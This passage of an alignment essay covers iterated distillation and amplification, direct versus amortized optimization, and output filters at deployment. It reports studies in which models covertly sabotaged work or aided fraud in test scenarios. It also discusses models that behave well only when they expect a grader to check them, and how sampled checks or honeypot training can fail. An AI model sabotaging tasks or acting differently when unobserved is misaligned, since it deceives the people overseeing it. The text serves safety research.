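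The two results are compatible because the training differed. OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. Anthropic's documents described a whole character, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. The comparison suggests that trained values can carry over to unfamiliar inputs, but that this depends heavily on the content of the training and on what follows it. Progress on known tests is also an incomplete guide to how models behave in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new simulated scenarios in which leading models covertly sabotaged work or helped with fraud. The researchers searched for such failures deliberately, so their rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

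### Iterated distillation and amplification

One well-known proposal for building safe AI requires alignment to survive distillation many times in a row. Paul Christiano devised it, and Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, summarized it. A human overseer $H$ first trains an assistant $A$ to do tasks as $H$ would. The overseer then gives many copies of the assistant parts of a larger problem and combines their work, which should lead to better decisions than either could make alone. This step is amplification. Distillation then trains a new, faster assistant to reproduce the group's decisions, and the cycle repeats:

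$$A \leftarrow \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A)).$$

The loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with a group led by a human in place of the tree search.

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must reliably preserve alignment, amplification must do so too, and at least some people must be able to become arbitrarily capable by delegating to assistants. Cotra does not specify either procedure, says both rely on capabilities that did not yet exist, and leaves open whether the training would be affordable. The non-profit Ought was gathering evidence on amplification and delegation, but Cotra names no similar effort for distillation. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the idea as very early and reports tests only on simple algorithmic tasks.

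Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person. But he objected that real imitations are inexact, and that their safety depends on the kind of error. A slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano would probably be safe, but a copy that merely passed for human could have any fault that people cannot detect. Similarly, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but hard to check that it doesn't also do something harmful.

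Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible, but argued that errors which make an assistant less competent are tolerable as long as they do not make it pursue the wrong ends. To detect the dangerous kind, Christiano hoped for overseers smarter than the model they check, with some view of its internal workings, and for methods of finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. Both were unsolved problems. Christiano also paid for objections, and *Prize for probable problems* lists $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

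Distillation has to be more reliable when it is repeated. If each round had a 1% chance of losing an important value and nothing restored it, the value would have only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 rounds. The human overseer in each round might notice the loss and correct it, but only if it shows in the assistant's work.

A reader of Cotra's essay argued that the scheme is safe if each assistant imitates the group but unsafe if it tries to earn the group's approval. Rejection sampling fine-tuning falls between the two, because the policy imitates texts that a model wrote and the overseer only approved. Any fault that the overseer cannot see therefore enters the training data.

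### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge drew a distinction in 2022 that offers a different reason to think distilled policies may be safe. Direct optimization searches for the best answer when a problem arrives. Amortized optimization does for problems in general what amortized inference does for posteriors, using a network trained on a data set $D$ of problems and solutions. In simplified form, the two are

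$$y_{\text{direct}}(x) = \arg\max_y\, r(x,y), \qquad y_{\text{amortized}}(x) = f_{\phi^*}(x),$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[L(y^*, f_\phi(x))\big],$$

where $r$ scores answers, $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $L$ measures its error. Tree search and best-of-n are direct, and a policy distilled from either is amortized.

A direct optimizer can behave in new ways when it is given more computation. If the selector wrongly ranks a harmful output first, and the base policy produces that output once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time and best-of-10,000 returns it almost every time. A policy that exactly copies best-of-16 still returns it 1.6% of the time, however much computation is available.

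On Millidge's account, amortized systems are safer because their behavior should stay close to their training data, and more training compute goes into fitting that data better. If unsafe actions are rare in the data, a better fit makes the system safer, and the main remaining danger is misgeneralization. Sudden jumps in ability are also less likely, because an amortized system needs many examples, while a search may need only the rules of the game and enough time.

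The same dependence on data makes a distilled policy less reliable on new inputs. A search that still has the rules can work out an answer to a position nobody has seen before, but a policy can only generalize from earlier positions. Millidge acknowledged this limit but hoped that scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and data, would make generalization predictable. A commenter replied that these laws describe error on familiar data, and that no one can list all the unfamiliar inputs a system might meet.

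Other commenters questioned the claim about safety. A large enough data set could contain the same unwanted solutions that a search would find, and removing them might be as hard as constraining the search. Any behavior can be described as modeling some distribution, so that description does not make a system harmless. A network might also learn to search internally because that is the best way to predict good solutions. Millidge thought this was possible but difficult for networks that do a fixed amount of computation per token.

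Reasoning models weaken that last protection, because they can try several approaches in writing before answering. Developers can also build a search around an amortized model. The commentary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum, which fits current systems better than a strict division. *Optimisation* (2026) draws a related distinction between behavior selected for its results and behavior guided by predictions of its results. Distillation produces the first kind, but a policy trained on texts full of planning may also learn the second.

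### A filter in use and a trained habit

The premise about new inputs matters only once the selector is removed. Suppose a selector accepts every good output and 1% of bad ones, and half of the base policy's outputs on a set of new prompts are bad. Out of 1,000 candidates, 500 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so a system that samples until an output passes returns a bad one about 1% of the time.

A distilled policy does as well as the selector on new prompts only if its training carries over to all of them. If it carries over to none, the policy behaves like the base policy and is bad half the time. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that the policy copies the selector exactly on some prompts and behaves like the base policy on the rest.

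| New prompts to which training carries over | Bad outputs from the distilled policy | Bad outputs with the filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 98% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

If the policy fails to generalize on even 2% of prompts, the rate of bad outputs doubles. Tests on familiar prompts would not reveal this, because the policy produces bad outputs only 1% of the time on those prompts.

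The filter has to generalize too. If the selector accepted 30% of bad outputs on the new prompts, 23% of the filtered system's answers would be bad. The result also depends on the policy being filtered. On prompts where 99% of candidates are bad, perhaps because an attacker wrote the prompts, about as many bad outputs pass as good ones, so half of the filtered system's answers are bad. A system that declined to answer after one rejection would give a bad answer to only 1% of these prompts, but it would answer only 2% of them.

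### Keeping the selector at deployment

A developer can distill the selector's judgments into the policy and still use the selector to filter outputs. In the case where training carries over to 80% of new prompts, this lowers the rate of bad outputs from 10.8% to about 1%. It also takes less computation than filtering the base policy, because fewer candidates fail. But if the selector always gives the same verdict on the same output, it cannot lower the rate below that. On prompts where the training worked, the policy's remaining bad outputs are ones the selector accepts.

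A second selector with different weaknesses could catch some of those outputs, as long as developers do not also train the policy on its choices. Otherwise the policy may learn to satisfy both selectors, and the second would no longer be an independent check. The honeypot scenarios became less useful for a similar reason. Kutasov and colleagues call training on them risky because it lowers the measured rate of misbehavior but does little to reduce misbehavior in general.

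Keeping the selector takes extra computation and delays every answer. Selectors are also harder to use with agents. A developer can discard a bad paragraph and generate another, but an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file, so the selector has to approve each action before it happens, often without knowing what the action will lead to.

The advantage of keeping the selector is that deployment stays closer to the conditions of training. If a policy behaves well partly because it predicts that a grader will check its outputs, as the late version of o3 appeared to, checking them in deployment keeps that prediction accurate. This protection fails if the policy can identify unchecked outputs, so a developer who checks only a sample to save money should choose the sample unpredictably.
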